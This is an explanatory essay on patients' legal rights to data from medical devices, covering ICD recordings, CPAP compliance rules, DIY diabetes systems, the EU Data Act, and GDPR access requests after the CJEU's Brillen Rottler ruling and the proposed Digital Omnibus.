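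Campos told Versel, in *Twitter helps data liberation advocate Campos to a small victory*, that the file was incomplete and contained only what had changed since the last report. He still depended on the clinic, which could bill for the service. Since the file came from the clinic's database, it probably could not contain recordings that only Medtronic held. Medtronic had made this arrangement for one patient who had campaigned for years, and its patient website still showed little more than the date of the next transmission.

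### The manufacturers' reasons

Medtronic did not object in principle to giving patients their data. David Steinhaus, its medical director for heart rhythm devices, said in KBIA's *Patients Crusade For Access To Their Medical Device Data* that the difficulty was presenting highly technical data so that patients could interpret them correctly, without causing "a lot of angst and difficulty for the physician". Boston Scientific made a similar point in MD+DI's *Should Patients Have Access to Implant Data?* (2012), adding that patients could get the necessary context at a regular appointment.

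Manufacturers also gave reasons that had nothing to do with patients' understanding:

- health-privacy law and the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States
- the cost of producing a useful format, and a lack of demand for it
- their business model, which was to provide treatment and not information.

The lack of demand is weak evidence that patients did not want the data. Few people ask a company for something that its own staff do not know exists, and Medtronic's staff sent Campos to his doctor several times. The business argument was probably more important. The manufacturers' customers were the hospitals and doctors who chose the devices, and clinics earned money by interpreting the data. According to IEEE Spectrum, manufacturers were also exploring selling data to health systems and insurers.

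Manufacturers also had a legal argument. Rowe (2018), in *Sharing Data*, describes them as accepting that patients have some right to their own medical data, but not one that outweighs the companies' intellectual property. *Patient Access to Health Device Data* (2024), a book chapter mainly about devices for home use, rejects this argument for measurements of the body, such as heart rate, because they are facts, which US copyright law does not protect. The chapter also argues that patients' data are not trade secrets, because they gain value when people combine and share them. Its reasoning works well for Lena's recorded signal, but is weaker for the exact checks that her ICD uses to tell one rhythm from another, which a competitor could copy.

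### Why health-privacy law did not help

The main American health-privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Its rules let patients inspect and copy the health information about them in a "designated record set" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Access of individuals to protected health information*, 2010). This set covers a health care provider's medical and billing records and other records used to make decisions about patients. "Covered entities", chiefly health insurers and most health care providers, must give patients this access.

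Campos could therefore demand his clinic's records. Versel explains that a manufacturer's report became part of those records only after a doctor had reviewed and signed it, and that raw device data did not count as part of them.

Whether a manufacturer has any duties under HIPAA depends on what it is doing at the time. In a letter to the industry's trade association, HHS Office for Civil Rights (2003), the government office that enforces the law, distinguished several roles:

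| What the manufacturer does | Its position under HIPAA |
| --- | --- |
| Sells a device and receives no patient information | No duties from the sale |
| Fits a device to a particular patient | Generally a health care provider, but not necessarily a covered entity |
| Uses patient information to train a clinic's staff | Probably a "business associate", which handles data on the clinic's behalf |
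| Collects information on the safety of its own product | Not a business associate for that purpose |

A patient could base an argument on the third row. If a manufacturer runs a monitoring service for clinics, some of the data on its servers may belong to the clinic's records, and the patient could ask the clinic for them. The request would not cover data that the manufacturer collects for its own purposes, and the clinic's contract with the manufacturer might prevent it from obtaining the rest.

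HHS's *When may a covered health care provider disclose protected health information* explains that a clinic may give a device manufacturer patient information without the patient's authorisation for work on the device's quality, safety or effectiveness. HIPAA therefore lets Campos's clinic send Medtronic data about his heart, but it gives him no general right to get data from Medtronic.

In the EU, he could have sent an access request to the manufacturer, provided it was a controller and not just working for the clinic. The EDPB's reading would require the answer to include the labels as well as the recordings. The EU's Data Act, which also covers home devices, now gives users of connected products another claim to the data they generate.

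### What the FDA changed

In 2011 the FDA told Campos that it had no jurisdiction over the raw data from implants. Manufacturers still cited the agency as an obstacle, arguing that the rules required them to send data only to doctors and that a version for patients would need the FDA's approval.

The FDA largely removed this excuse in October 2017. Its *Manufacturers Sharing Patient-Specific Information from Medical Devices with Patients Upon Request* (2017) states that manufacturers may generally give patients their own data on request without another FDA review. It also says that answers should be comprehensive and up to date, and that manufacturers should advise patients to take any questions to their doctors.

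But the guidance creates no right. It states that the law does not require manufacturers to share, and that "should" means a recommendation. *Industry, Patient Groups Respond to FDA Guidance on Sharing Patient-Specific Device Data* (Mezher, 2016) reported that AdvaMed, the industry's trade association, had lobbied to leave the decision with manufacturers and wanted doctors to be the main channel. The final version is also narrower than the draft, which *CDRH Finalizes Guidance Regarding Sharing of Patient-Specific Information from Medical Devices* (Mullen, 2017) reported had covered information that manufacturers send without a request.

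The FDA's definition of patient data covers some inferences. It includes recorded heart activity, alarms and device failures, but leaves out the manufacturer's interpretations unless the device normally reports them to the patient or the doctor. The label "ventricular fibrillation" on Lena's episode would be covered because her clinic sees it. If the manufacturer calculated a risk score for her on its own servers and told nobody, the guidance would not cover it.

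### Permission to break the encryption

Campos also thought of intercepting the signal between his implant and the bedside monitor, which he compared to "eavesdropping into my own phone call". But manufacturers increasingly encrypted these transmissions, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally prohibits breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. A compilation of heart data might count as one.

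Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from this ban. Campos and three other researchers applied with the help of a Harvard law clinic and won an exemption in October 2015. Sellars (2015) describes the arguments in *DMCA Exemption Granted for Med Device Research, Patient Access to Data*. The US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported the patients because someone who first sees an abnormal reading at an appointment weeks later will probably not remember what they were doing when it was recorded. The Copyright Office worried that frequent requests to an implant would drain its battery, so the exemption allowed people only to listen to signals that the device was already sending.

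The exemption also required patients to break the encryption themselves. Campos had told On the Media that he was not an engineer and was looking for someone to help him, so the first version, which he had helped to win, did little for him.

In 2021 a new coalition that included Campos asked for permission for helpers and for devices outside the body (Hardesty, 2021, *A healthy hack for data*). The Librarian renewed the exemption again in October 2024, unopposed, for three years. The Federal Register notice (2024) cites Campos's experience as evidence that patients still need it.

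| | 2015 exemption | 2024 exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices | Wholly or partly implanted, with their monitors | Any medical device, with its monitor |
| Who may break the lock | The patient | The patient or someone acting for them |
| Method | Only listening to existing transmissions | No such limit |
| Other laws | Breaking another law forfeits the exemption | The exemption is no defence against other laws |

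The wider text lets people without technical skills use the exemption, but it removes only one ground on which a manufacturer could sue. The manufacturer does not have to supply a key or explain its data format, and it may strengthen the encryption in its next model. The exemption also does not clearly protect a company that sells a decryption tool, because the law separately bans trafficking in such tools and the Librarian cannot make exceptions to that ban.

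So Campos gained permission to take his data, but not a right to be given them. In 2021, six years after the first exemption, he said that patients still could not get raw, real-time data from their devices.

Medtronic and other manufacturers now offer phone apps that replace the bedside monitor for some newer implants. However, an app can relay a recording without displaying it. Medtronic's app shows patients information such as battery status and whether a transmission went through, but not how the device classified an episode.

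### Contesting a label

Suppose Lena gets the recording of her shock. Her cardiologist sees the irregular intervals, recognises atrial fibrillation and notes that the device was wrong. HIPAA would also let her ask the clinic to amend its record, although the clinic may refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete.

Correcting the label does not make Lena's next shock less likely, because the ICD will apply the same rule when she next climbs the stairs. Marta, the nurse whose score the agency's software recalculated every night, had the same problem with a prediction based on accurate records. Lena's problem is easier to fix, because she needs a new threshold and a clinician can set one in minutes.

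Campos's ICD stimulated his heart at night whenever it beat fewer than 60 times a minute, which was the factory setting. This woke or disturbed him enough that he asked for a limit of 50. He had no right to the change, so he needed his doctor's agreement. His doctor argued that he would get used to it but eventually agreed, as Campos recounts in Quantified Self's *My Device, My Body, My Data* (2015).

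Patients have less influence over what manufacturers learn from their data. By 2011 Medtronic had a database of 400,000 patients with implanted defibrillators. Manufacturers used such data to monitor and improve their products, according to a press summary on TagTeam, *Man with defibrillator demands access to his own heart's information* (2012). This use does not establish that they were training algorithms at the time.

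Manufacturers have since begun to use trained software on patients' transmissions. In 2021 Medtronic introduced AccuRhythm AI for an implanted heart monitor that records rhythms but cannot deliver shocks. The software runs on the company's servers and rechecks the monitor's alerts. Medtronic reported that the software removed about 74 percent of false alerts for atrial fibrillation and kept more than 99 percent of the true ones. Such programs learn from large numbers of recordings labelled by people, so one patient's transmissions can affect how the software classifies another's.

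The figures are good news for clinics, which have to check every alert. If a clinic received 1,000 alerts, of which 400 were true, software with this accuracy would leave it about 396 true alerts and 156 false ones. Lena knows that her ICD made a decision because she felt the shock, but the four patients whose true alerts the software dismissed would have no reason to ask for their recordings, and neither would their doctors.

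### Would the data mislead or harm patients?

Campos's experiments with coffee show how a patient can draw wrong conclusions. In 2011 he linked his abnormal rhythms to Scotch whisky and caffeine by noting when he felt dizzy, and he gave up coffee. By 2015 he had changed his mind about caffeine. He reported having more episodes in a year without it than in the six years when he drank it, and wrote that it seemed to be good for his heart.

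Manufacturers could cite this as proof that patients misread their data. Many things, including the progress of his disease, could explain why one man's worst year was his year without coffee. But he drew his first conclusion from symptoms alone, and the device's later figures at least made him question it. Withholding the recordings cannot stop patients from theorising about their own hearts. Eric Topol, a cardiologist, told MIT Technology Review that the data could help establish whether a patient's light-headedness was related to an abnormal rhythm.

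The OpenNotes study, published in 2012, tested the concern about anxiety and workload on a larger scale, with 105 American primary care doctors who let patients read their visit notes online. Of the 5,391 patients who opened a note and answered a survey, 77 to 87 percent at each of the three sites felt more in control of their care, and 1 to 8 percent reported confusion, worry or offence. Patients did not send their doctors more messages, and at most 5 percent of the doctors reported longer visits.

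The patients who answered had chosen to read their notes, so they were probably less anxious about them than others would have been. Doctors' notes are also written in sentences, whereas an ICD recording is a jagged line that some doctors find hard to read. The study therefore weakens the general claim that patients cannot cope with their records, but it does not show how thousands of people would react to an alert about their heart at night. For alerts, a short delay or an explanation alongside the recording might be justified. David Lee Scher, a doctor who commented on Campos's campaign, proposed websites with summaries and explanations, and a panel of patients and heart specialists to work on the question.

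The harm a misunderstanding can do also depends on what the patient can do next. FORCE, an American group for people with hereditary cancer risks, warned the FDA that patients who misread a genetic test might make life-altering decisions about surgery. Someone who misreads an ICD recording might panic or ignore a warning, but cannot use a copy of the data to change the implant's settings.

Campos refused remote monitoring in protest for a time, so a fault in his ICD might have gone unnoticed until his next clinic visit, 6 to 12 months later. He admitted he was risking his health to make a political point. Later he spent 14 months without health insurance because insurers rejected him over his heart condition. He bought a clinic's device programmer on eBay and paid for a two-week course in South Carolina to learn how to use it.

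The programmer finally gave him access to his implant. It also let him change the treatment or switch the device off, which he could not have done with a copy of his recordings.

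## Sleep apnoea machines and glucose sensors: raw data without the inference

A patient can take the memory card out of a home device or connect the device to a computer, which Hugo Campos could not do with his implant. But home devices also send data to other people. Many people with sleep apnoea, whose throats close repeatedly during sleep, use a machine that keeps the throat open by blowing air through a mask. Most recent machines report each night's use over a mobile connection to the manufacturer's servers, where the equipment supplier, the doctor and sometimes the insurer can see it. Tony Schmidt, an IT specialist in Texas, told ProPublica in 2018 that he had not known his machine was doing this.

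### Twenty-one nights out of thirty

Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, covers the machine only conditionally for the first three months, according to *Positive Airway Pressure (PAP)* (2013) by CGS Medicare, a contractor that processes Medicare claims. To keep the coverage, a patient must use the machine for at least four hours a night on 70 percent of the nights in a period of 30 consecutive days, or 21 nights. The patient must also see a clinician again between the 31st and the 91st day, and the clinician must record that the symptoms have improved. Other large American insurers have adopted the same usage threshold.

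The rule counts nights and ignores the total. Two invented patients, Walter and Petra, show the effect in their first 30 nights:

| | Walter | Petra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nights of at least four hours | 20, at 6.5 hours each | 21, at exactly 4 hours each |
| Other nights | One of 3 hours 54 minutes, nine of 1.5 hours | Nine without the machine |
| Total use | 147.4 hours | 84 hours |
| Share of nights that count | 66.7 percent | 70 percent |
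| Result | Fails | Passes |

Walter used the machine for 63 hours more than Petra but missed the threshold by six minutes on one night. He still has time, because the 30 nights can fall "any time during the first three months". If his first night was too short to count and he sleeps 6.5 hours with the mask on night 31, nights 2 to 31 will include 21 that count. He needs to meet the threshold in only one of the 61 periods of 30 consecutive nights that fit within 90 nights.

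If he never manages it, Medicare stops paying the rent, and he has to return the machine, pay for it himself or qualify again. To qualify again he has to spend a night in a facility for a repeat sleep study, according to Noridian Medicare's *Clinician Checklist for Positive Airway Pressure Devices*, a guide from another Medicare contractor.

The threshold has a thin scientific basis. Investigators in a 1993 study of 35 patients needed a definition of regular use and chose four hours on 70 percent of days. Later research found that some symptoms kept improving up to six or more hours a night, so four hours is not the point at which the treatment starts to work. Medicare has a reason to check use, since patients don't benefit from a machine they don't use. *Continuous Positive Airway Pressure Devices & Accessories*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives an improper payment rate of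 12.5 percent for these devices in the 2024 reporting period, although that figure can include payments with missing paperwork as well as waste. Medicare sets no comparable minimum for glucose monitors, which cost more.

### Can Walter see the label and contest it?

Walter can usually see his hours on the machine's screen or in the manufacturer's app. If his machine has a memory card, he can open the detailed recordings with OSCAR, a free program that volunteers maintain. HIPAA normally also requires the supplier that bills Medicare to give him a copy of its records, including its finding that he did not comply.

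The figure he sees is already partly an inference. CGS does not accept machines that report only how long the device or its blower was on, because a machine can run with nobody wearing the mask. The software therefore has to work out from the pressure and airflow whether someone is breathing through the mask. In a CGS example, a patient's hour counter rises from 500 to 650 in a month, an average of five hours a night. That is not enough evidence, because 15 nights of eight hours and 15 of two hours give the same total, but only the eight-hour nights count.

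Walter has grounds to contest the record if the software mistook a leaking mask for an empty one, or if a night's data never reached the server. He can also lose a night because many machines start a new day at noon. If he works a night shift and sleeps from nine in the morning until three in the afternoon, the software assigns three hours to one day and three to the next, and the first day has too few hours to count.

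He can ask the supplier to amend its record to correct such errors. He can also appeal to Medicare, but only after it refuses a claim, so he may have to ask the supplier to bill Medicare anyway and accept that he might owe the rent. At the first stage, the contractor applies the four-hour rule as written because it is part of a formal coverage policy. Reviewers at later stages may depart from the policy, though they must give it substantial weight. He could therefore appeal on the ground that he slept 147 hours with the mask, but he would have to continue the appeal past the first stage while he pays for the machine.

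### Patients who built their own system

People with type 1 diabetes have to inject or pump insulin, and too large a dose can kill them. Many wear a sensor under the skin that estimates their glucose every five minutes. In 2013 John Costik, a software engineer in New York State, wanted to follow his young son's glucose readings from work. The boy's Dexcom sensor displayed them only on a handheld receiver with a range of a few metres. Costik wrote a program that read the receiver through its USB port and sent the values to the internet. Other parents and engineers developed his work into Nightscout, a free system published in 2014 that shows the readings on any phone.

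Dana Lewis, a patient in Seattle, slept through her sensor's alarms. She and Scott Leibrand used Costik's code to send her readings to a phone with louder alarms, then added a program that predicted her future glucose levels. They connected the program to an old Medtronic pump that accepted wireless commands and published the design in 2015 as OpenAPS, an "artificial pancreas" that people could build themselves. Others wrote similar phone programs, such as Loop and AndroidAPS.

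Every few minutes, these programs take a new glucose reading and repeat a short calculation. Suppose Lewis's glucose is 10 millimoles per litre, and 1.5 units of earlier insulin are still working. If each unit lowers her glucose by 2, the program predicts 10 − 1.5 × 2 = 7. With a target of 6, she needs another half unit, so the program raises the pump's background rate by one unit an hour for 30 minutes. Real versions also account for meals and recent trends. Because the code is public, a user can see the prediction, find out which inputs produced it, and change the settings, which Campos could not do without his doctor.

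The best evidence on safety comes from CREATE, a randomised trial published in 2022. In it, 97 people aged 7 to 70 used a sensor and a pump, and an open-source program controlled the insulin for about half of them. After 24 weeks, the people using the program spent 71 percent of the time in the recommended glucose range, up from 61 percent, while the other group's share fell from 58 to 55 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. However, the participants had training and support from a research team, which people who build the system at home may lack.

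An observational study of 558 Loop users reflects ordinary conditions better than the trial does. Over six months, their time in range rose from 67 to 73 percent, and the rate of severe low-glucose episodes they reported fell by about 90 percent. The study had no comparison group, and the earlier rate was based on participants' memory. Together, the study and the trial make it hard to argue that patients cannot use their own data safely. In January 2023 the FDA cleared a version of Loop from the non-profit organisation Tidepool.

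### What the Data Act gives a user

Costik had to extract his son's readings himself. In the EU he would now have a claim to them under the Data Act, a regulation that has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers connected products, meaning products that collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit that data. These include glucose sensors, insulin pumps and sleep apnoea machines.

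The claim belongs to the user, who is not always the data subject. A user is anyone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it for a time, or receives a service connected with it. Someone who rents a sleep apnoea machine is normally a user. A hospital that owns the pumps it lends out is also a user and may ask for the data. Because these are the patient's personal data, the manufacturer may release them to the hospital only if the GDPR allows it. The patient's own claim depends on the terms of the loan agreement.

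On request, the company that holds the data must give the user the data it can readily obtain from the product, along with the information needed to interpret it. The data must be free, machine-readable and, where feasible, provided continuously and in real time. Real-time access matters to anyone running a program like Loop, because a three-hour-old glucose value is useless for choosing a dose. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed so that users can easily access their data from the start.

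The user can have the data sent to someone else, such as an app developer, a doctor or a research project. The recipient may use the data only for the agreed purpose and may not use them to build a competing device. Very large platforms that the EU has designated as gatekeepers, including Apple and Alphabet, cannot receive data this way. Small manufacturers are largely exempt from the duty to share.

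According to the Act's preamble, the duty excludes information "inferred or derived" from the data through additional investment, particularly through proprietary algorithms, unless the user and the company agree otherwise. The duty does cover raw readings and the processing needed to turn a signal into a physical quantity such as temperature, pressure or flow rate.

Glucose values are a borderline case between raw and inferred data. The sensor measures a tiny electric current, and the manufacturer's algorithm converts it into a concentration. That algorithm is proprietary and took a lot of work to develop. But its output is a measurement, and the current alone would be useless to the user, so the better reading is that the glucose value is covered.

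Little is known about how well companies comply. In *One year of the Data Act* (2026), FIGIEFA, the car-parts distributors' association, announced an assessment for October covering more than 25 vehicle manufacturers. Medical devices have had less attention.

### One reading and one prediction

Sofia, a hypothetical patient in Lisbon, wears a glucose sensor. At 02:10 it measures 4.6 millimoles per litre. The manufacturer's server calculates and stores a 35 percent risk that her glucose will be dangerously low within two hours.

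| | The reading of 4.6 | The 35 percent risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data Act | Yes, in real time where feasible | No, unless her contract promises it |
| GDPR, right to a copy | Yes, normally within a month | Probably yes |
| GDPR, right to data portability | Yes, if the company relies on her consent or a contract | No, as regulators read it |

The second row follows from the exam-script case, because the risk is an assessment of Sofia that the company uses to warn her. The third row refers to Article 20 of the GDPR, which lets people move data they have "provided" from one company to another. Regulators count readings from a device as provided, but not what the company infers from them.

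Sofia needs both laws to test the software. The Data Act gives her the readings quickly, and the GDPR gives her the predictions, though too late to act on. If the server put her risk of low glucose at 35 percent on 100 occasions, and her readings show low glucose after only ten of them, the software exaggerates her risk. She might then have a reason to stop eating sugar at two in the morning. She can't run this test if the app calculates the risk on her phone and never transmits or stores it, because the manufacturer would have no predictions to copy for her.

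The same division would apply to Walter if he lived in Europe. He could claim the airflow data and probably the nightly hours of use under the Data Act. The supplier's "non-compliant" label would be inferred from those hours, so he would need the GDPR to see it.

### The manufacturers' objections

Manufacturers argue that patients who process their own data can hurt themselves. In May 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes systems after a patient received an insulin overdose. An unofficial program had converted the sensor's signal into glucose values that were too high, and an unofficial dosing system had acted on them. The danger is real, but the program was replacing the manufacturer's conversion, and a right to the finished glucose value in real time removes one reason to use such a program.

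A second objection concerns security. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled older insulin pumps because someone nearby could connect to them wirelessly and change their settings. OpenAPS had relied on the same weakness. The recall is a strong argument against pumps that accept commands from strangers, but a much weaker one against letting patients read data, since a device can send out readings without accepting instructions. The Data Act lets a company and a user agree to restrict access if access would undermine legally required security and seriously endanger someone's health or safety.

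The Act also allows a company to encrypt its data, provided that this does not hinder the user's right to obtain them. Users may not remove the encryption without the company's agreement. A European patient who broke a sensor's encryption would therefore probably breach the Act, even if the manufacturer had wrongly ignored a request for the data. American patients have an exemption from the copyright ban on breaking such encryption.

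The remaining objection is trade secrets. As with heart recordings, it is weak for a measurement such as Sofia's 4.6. It is stronger for the raw current together with the sensor's calibration values, because a competitor might learn from them how the conversion works. The Act does not exempt such data, but the company must first identify the secrets and agree on confidentiality measures with the user. According to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), the company may refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, case by case, if it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely despite those measures, and it must notify the national authority.

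### The Digital Omnibus and trade secrets

The Commission's Digital Omnibus would give companies another ground for refusal. Under the draft text in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 22 June, a company could refuse if disclosure to the user or the chosen recipient carried a high risk that the secrets would unlawfully reach entities in countries with weaker protection. It would be enough that such an entity controls a recipient in the EU. The company would have to justify the refusal in writing and notify the authority, and it could not refuse everyone from a particular country. The user could challenge the refusal before the authority, a court or a dispute settlement body.

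This would change nothing for most patients who want their glucose values, but it could affect open-source projects that need the raw signal. Nightscout's volunteers live in many countries, publish their work and have no company behind them to sign a confidentiality agreement. A manufacturer could already argue that sharing secrets with such a project would cause it serious damage. Under the draft, it could instead cite where the volunteers live, without estimating its losses.

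The member states disagreed about whether this goes too far. Germany, Portugal, Italy, Austria, Spain and France were among those that wanted stronger protection, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. Some governments wanted to drop the automatic notification to the authorities, but the June draft kept it. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026), Czechia objected that the wider exemptions would undermine the main principles of the Data Act. It preferred an earlier text, as did the Netherlands, Belgium, Malta and Greece.

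Germany had called its preferred solution a "handbrake mechanism". Cornelißen reports that Germany's main criticism of the position the Council adopted in October was that trade secrets were still too weakly protected. Two weeks earlier, Austria had complained that the compromise lacked clear rules for access requests involving trade secrets and that guidelines from the Commission would not provide enough certainty, according to APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), a government press release.

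By contrast, draft amendments published by the European Parliament (2026) in June would keep refusal as a last resort and require companies to try technical, organisational and contractual safeguards first. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, rejects the Omnibus as a whole and wants any final text to preserve users' control over their data. For a project like Nightscout, the outcome may depend on what counts as a contractual safeguard when the recipient is a group of volunteers.

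## When a request may be refused: the Brillen Rottler case and the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus would also change the GDPR's rules on refusing access requests by giving more weight to a person's reason for asking. At present the reason hardly matters. The Amsterdam drivers wanted evidence for a dispute about their employment status, and the judges still ordered Uber and Ola to answer their requests.

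### Asking without giving a reason

A patient in Germany suspected his dentist of making mistakes and asked for his records (Covington, *CJEU holds that GDPR right of access overrules local laws*, 2023). The dentist replied that German law required the patient to pay for the copies. In *Case C‑307/22* (2023), the CJEU held that the patient did not have to give a reason and that the first copy was free. A controller may charge only for further copies of the same data, and a member state cannot change this to protect dentists' finances.

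A commentary in ZWP online, a dental trade publication, disputes that a patient's reason for requesting his records should be irrelevant. But a patient often cannot know what he will do with them until he has read them. If they show careful treatment, he will probably drop the idea of suing.

A controller can still refuse a request if it proves that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In January 2025 the CJEU interpreted nearly identical words in the rules for supervisory authorities. The Austrian authority had refused to act on a complaint from a man who had filed 77 similar ones in about 20 months. The court held that the number of complaints alone did not justify the refusal and that the authority had to show an abusive intention.

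### Thirteen days after signing up

In March 2023 a man living in Austria, whom the court calls TC, subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in the German town of Arnsberg. Thirteen days later he sent the company an access request. The company refused within the one-month deadline and told him to drop the matter. He maintained his request and claimed 1,000 euros in compensation.

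Brillen Rottler then asked the local court in Arnsberg to declare that it owed him nothing. It pointed to media reports, blog posts and lawyers' articles that described a pattern in which TC signed up for a company's newsletter, requested his data and demanded money. TC maintained that his request was legitimate. The Arnsberg court asked the CJEU whether a company could refuse someone's first request as excessive.

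The CJEU ruled on 19 March 2026 that even a first request can be excessive (*Rechtssache C-526/24*, 2026). In ordinary language, "excessive" can describe the nature of a request as well as the number of requests, and the GDPR mentions repetition only as an example. The court also relied on the general principle that nobody may use EU law fraudulently or abusively. But it read the exception narrowly because it limits a right, so a company may rely on it "only exceptionally", according to the CJEU's *Monthly case law digest March 2026* (2026).

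To refuse a first request, the controller has to prove two things:

1. Objectively, the person met the formal conditions for a request, but the request did not serve the purpose of the right of access, which is to let people learn how a company uses their data and check that the use is lawful.
2. Subjectively, the person intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for it.

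The relevant circumstances include whether the person gave the data voluntarily and why, how soon the request followed, and how they behaved. Reports about earlier claims count as evidence only if something else confirms them. A request after thirteen days proves little by itself, since someone who has just received an unexpected advertisement might write as quickly. The Arnsberg court has to decide whether Brillen Rottler's evidence is sufficient.

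*Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) does not undo the patient's victory over his dentist. He had sought treatment, not a GDPR claim, and the CJEU cited his case without criticism. However, the operative part of the ruling describes an abusive intention "such as" artificially creating the conditions for an advantage. This leaves room for other kinds of abuse, and companies will probably argue about what they include.

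### What a wrongful refusal costs

The CJEU also ruled on compensation, partly in favour of people whose access requests a company refuses. Lower courts had disagreed about whether Article 82 of the GDPR covers only harm from the use of data. The CJEU held that it also covers harm from a violation of the right of access, because a company usually violates that right by doing nothing.

The person still has to prove actual harm. Losing control of one's data, or not knowing whether a company is using them, can count as harm, and national courts may not set a minimum level of seriousness. But the violation alone is not enough, and a fear of misuse must be well founded. The claim also fails if the person's own conduct was the decisive cause of the harm. Someone who hands over data in order to create a claim therefore gets no compensation, because they caused the uncertainty themselves.

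Brillen Rottler could probably have avoided the dispute by answering the request. A newsletter subscriber's file may contain little more than a name, an e-mail address and a sign-up date, and a company that sends a full copy on time has not violated the right of access. Answering is harder for a credit bureau or an AI developer, because a complete answer may require explaining a score or searching a training dataset.

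### The Commission's proposal

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus four months before the ruling. The part still under negotiation covers the GDPR, the Data Act, cookies and cyber incident reporting.

The proposed access clause, as quoted in Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*, would let a controller charge for or refuse a request if the person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret a law, gives examples of abuse:

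- provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation
- using the right only to harm the controller
- offering to withdraw the request in return for a benefit.

The same recital would ease the burden of proof by requiring a company to show only to a "reasonable level" that a request is excessive. The Commission reasoned that the requester holds most of the evidence of abuse, outside the company's reach. Under the recital, people should also be "as specific as possible", and "overly broad and undifferentiated requests" would count as excessive.

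The blog post *C-526/24 Brillen Rottler* (2026) concludes that the judgment and the proposal point in the same direction. This is true of the proposal's first example, which describes TC's alleged method almost exactly. But the Court required clear proof, whereas the Commission would accept less. The Court also did not hold that asking for too much is abuse. The Commission's clause could also cover people who gave their data for ordinary reasons and later needed the data for something else.

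Mondaq points out that the person would still have to "abuse" the right, so another purpose might not be enough by itself to justify a refusal. This is the best reply to critics who fear that every lawsuit would justify one. But the clause seems to define abuse by the person's purpose. A cautious court could read it narrowly, especially since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees access to one's data without mentioning a purpose, but a company's legal department would have little reason to do so.

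### The Council's drafts

The member states' governments in the Council moved away from this wording early. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, replaced the recital's reference to other purposes with an "abusive intention" that the controller can demonstrate. It narrowed the second example to "identical or largely similar requests" that someone sends in excessive numbers solely to cause harm, and kept the example about withdrawing a request in return for a benefit.

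The Digital Omnibus draft appeared a month before Brillen Rottler, so its idea of an abusive intention probably comes from the Austrian case about the 77 complaints. The draft would therefore mostly write existing case law into the GDPR.

EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed other changes. The Council also appeared to have dropped the Commission's new definition of scientific research and its rewrite of Article 22, which union researchers had expected to weaken the drivers' position. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* still warned that "dangerous risks remain".

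By June the governments had discussed five compromise texts, the latest of which amended fourteen articles of the GDPR, according to the Council of the European Union's note on the negotiating mandate. The February wording is therefore a guide to the Council's direction, not the final text. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026.

In March the EU's heads of government called for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of 2026. The Digital Omnibus will miss that date, because the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027. Until the two institutions agree, the present GDPR and the Brillen Rottler ruling apply.

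### A driver, a patient and a journalist

Three hypothetical cases show why the wording matters. Karim drives for a ride-hailing platform and wants his trip records to support a claim for unpaid wages. Greta wants her records from a clinic she may sue. Nora, a journalist, opens an account with a lending app and asks for her credit score so she can report on how the app rates people.

| | Present law, after Brillen Rottler | Commission's proposal | Council's February draft |
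| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karim | The platform must answer | The platform can argue that a wage claim is not data protection | The platform must answer, unless he offers to drop the request for a benefit |
| Greta | The clinic must answer | The clinic can make the same argument | The clinic must answer |
| Nora | The app probably must answer | The app can argue that journalism is not data protection | The app probably must answer |
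| Someone who acts as TC allegedly did | The company may refuse if it proves the intention | The company may refuse with less proof | The company may refuse if it proves the intention |

Karim wants money, but he also wants to know whether the platform recorded his hours correctly, which is clearly a data protection purpose. The Commission's wording does not settle which purpose should count.

The last example in the recital could apply to Karim under the February draft as well. Suppose he asks for his records, the platform offers to settle, and both sides agree to drop all claims and requests. Many disputes end this way, but it resembles withdrawing a request in exchange for a benefit. The draft avoids most of this problem if courts look at his intention at the time he sent the request. A request that arrives with an offer to withdraw it for payment is much more suspicious than one he drops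 months later.

The rule on broad requests would also affect Karim. A driver who does not know that the platform's staff have tagged his profile cannot ask for the tag by name, so "all the data you hold about me" may be the most precise request he can make.

Greta is in the same position as the dentist's patient. The Commission's wording could allow a clinic to refuse her request for the reason the judges declared irrelevant in 2023. A request from a patient like Hugo Campos might also fail, since he wanted his implant's recordings for purely medical reasons.

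Nora's is the hardest case under present law because she is a little like TC. She gave her data voluntarily, had no real need for a loan, and asked for access soon afterwards. But she wants to find out how the app uses her data, which is what the right is for, and she does not plan to demand compensation. Under the February draft, the app could argue that she wants to harm its reputation, but it would have to show that harm was her only aim, which is difficult if she also wants to inform the public. The Commission's wording gives the app an easier argument, which is a problem when her report is about whether the app treats people lawfully.

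### Cost, tactics and mass requests

Businesses have real grievances about access requests. Freshfields' *When does a GDPR violation trigger compensation* (2026) says claimants have "weaponized" the right of access to manufacture violations and extract money, and that such claims are increasing. ZwillGen (2026), another law firm, also sees more strategic requests, but expects the ruling to help companies less in everyday practice than their positive reaction suggests.

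A hypothetical example shows why the tactic can work. Someone who signs up for 200 newsletters and demands 1,000 euros from each company that mishandles his access request might find 40 that answer late or not at all. If half of them pay to avoid hiring a lawyer, he earns 20,000 euros. Brillen Rottler makes a lawsuit riskier for him because he would have to prove harm. The ruling protects a small shop less in practice, because the owner has to know about it and be willing to go to court.

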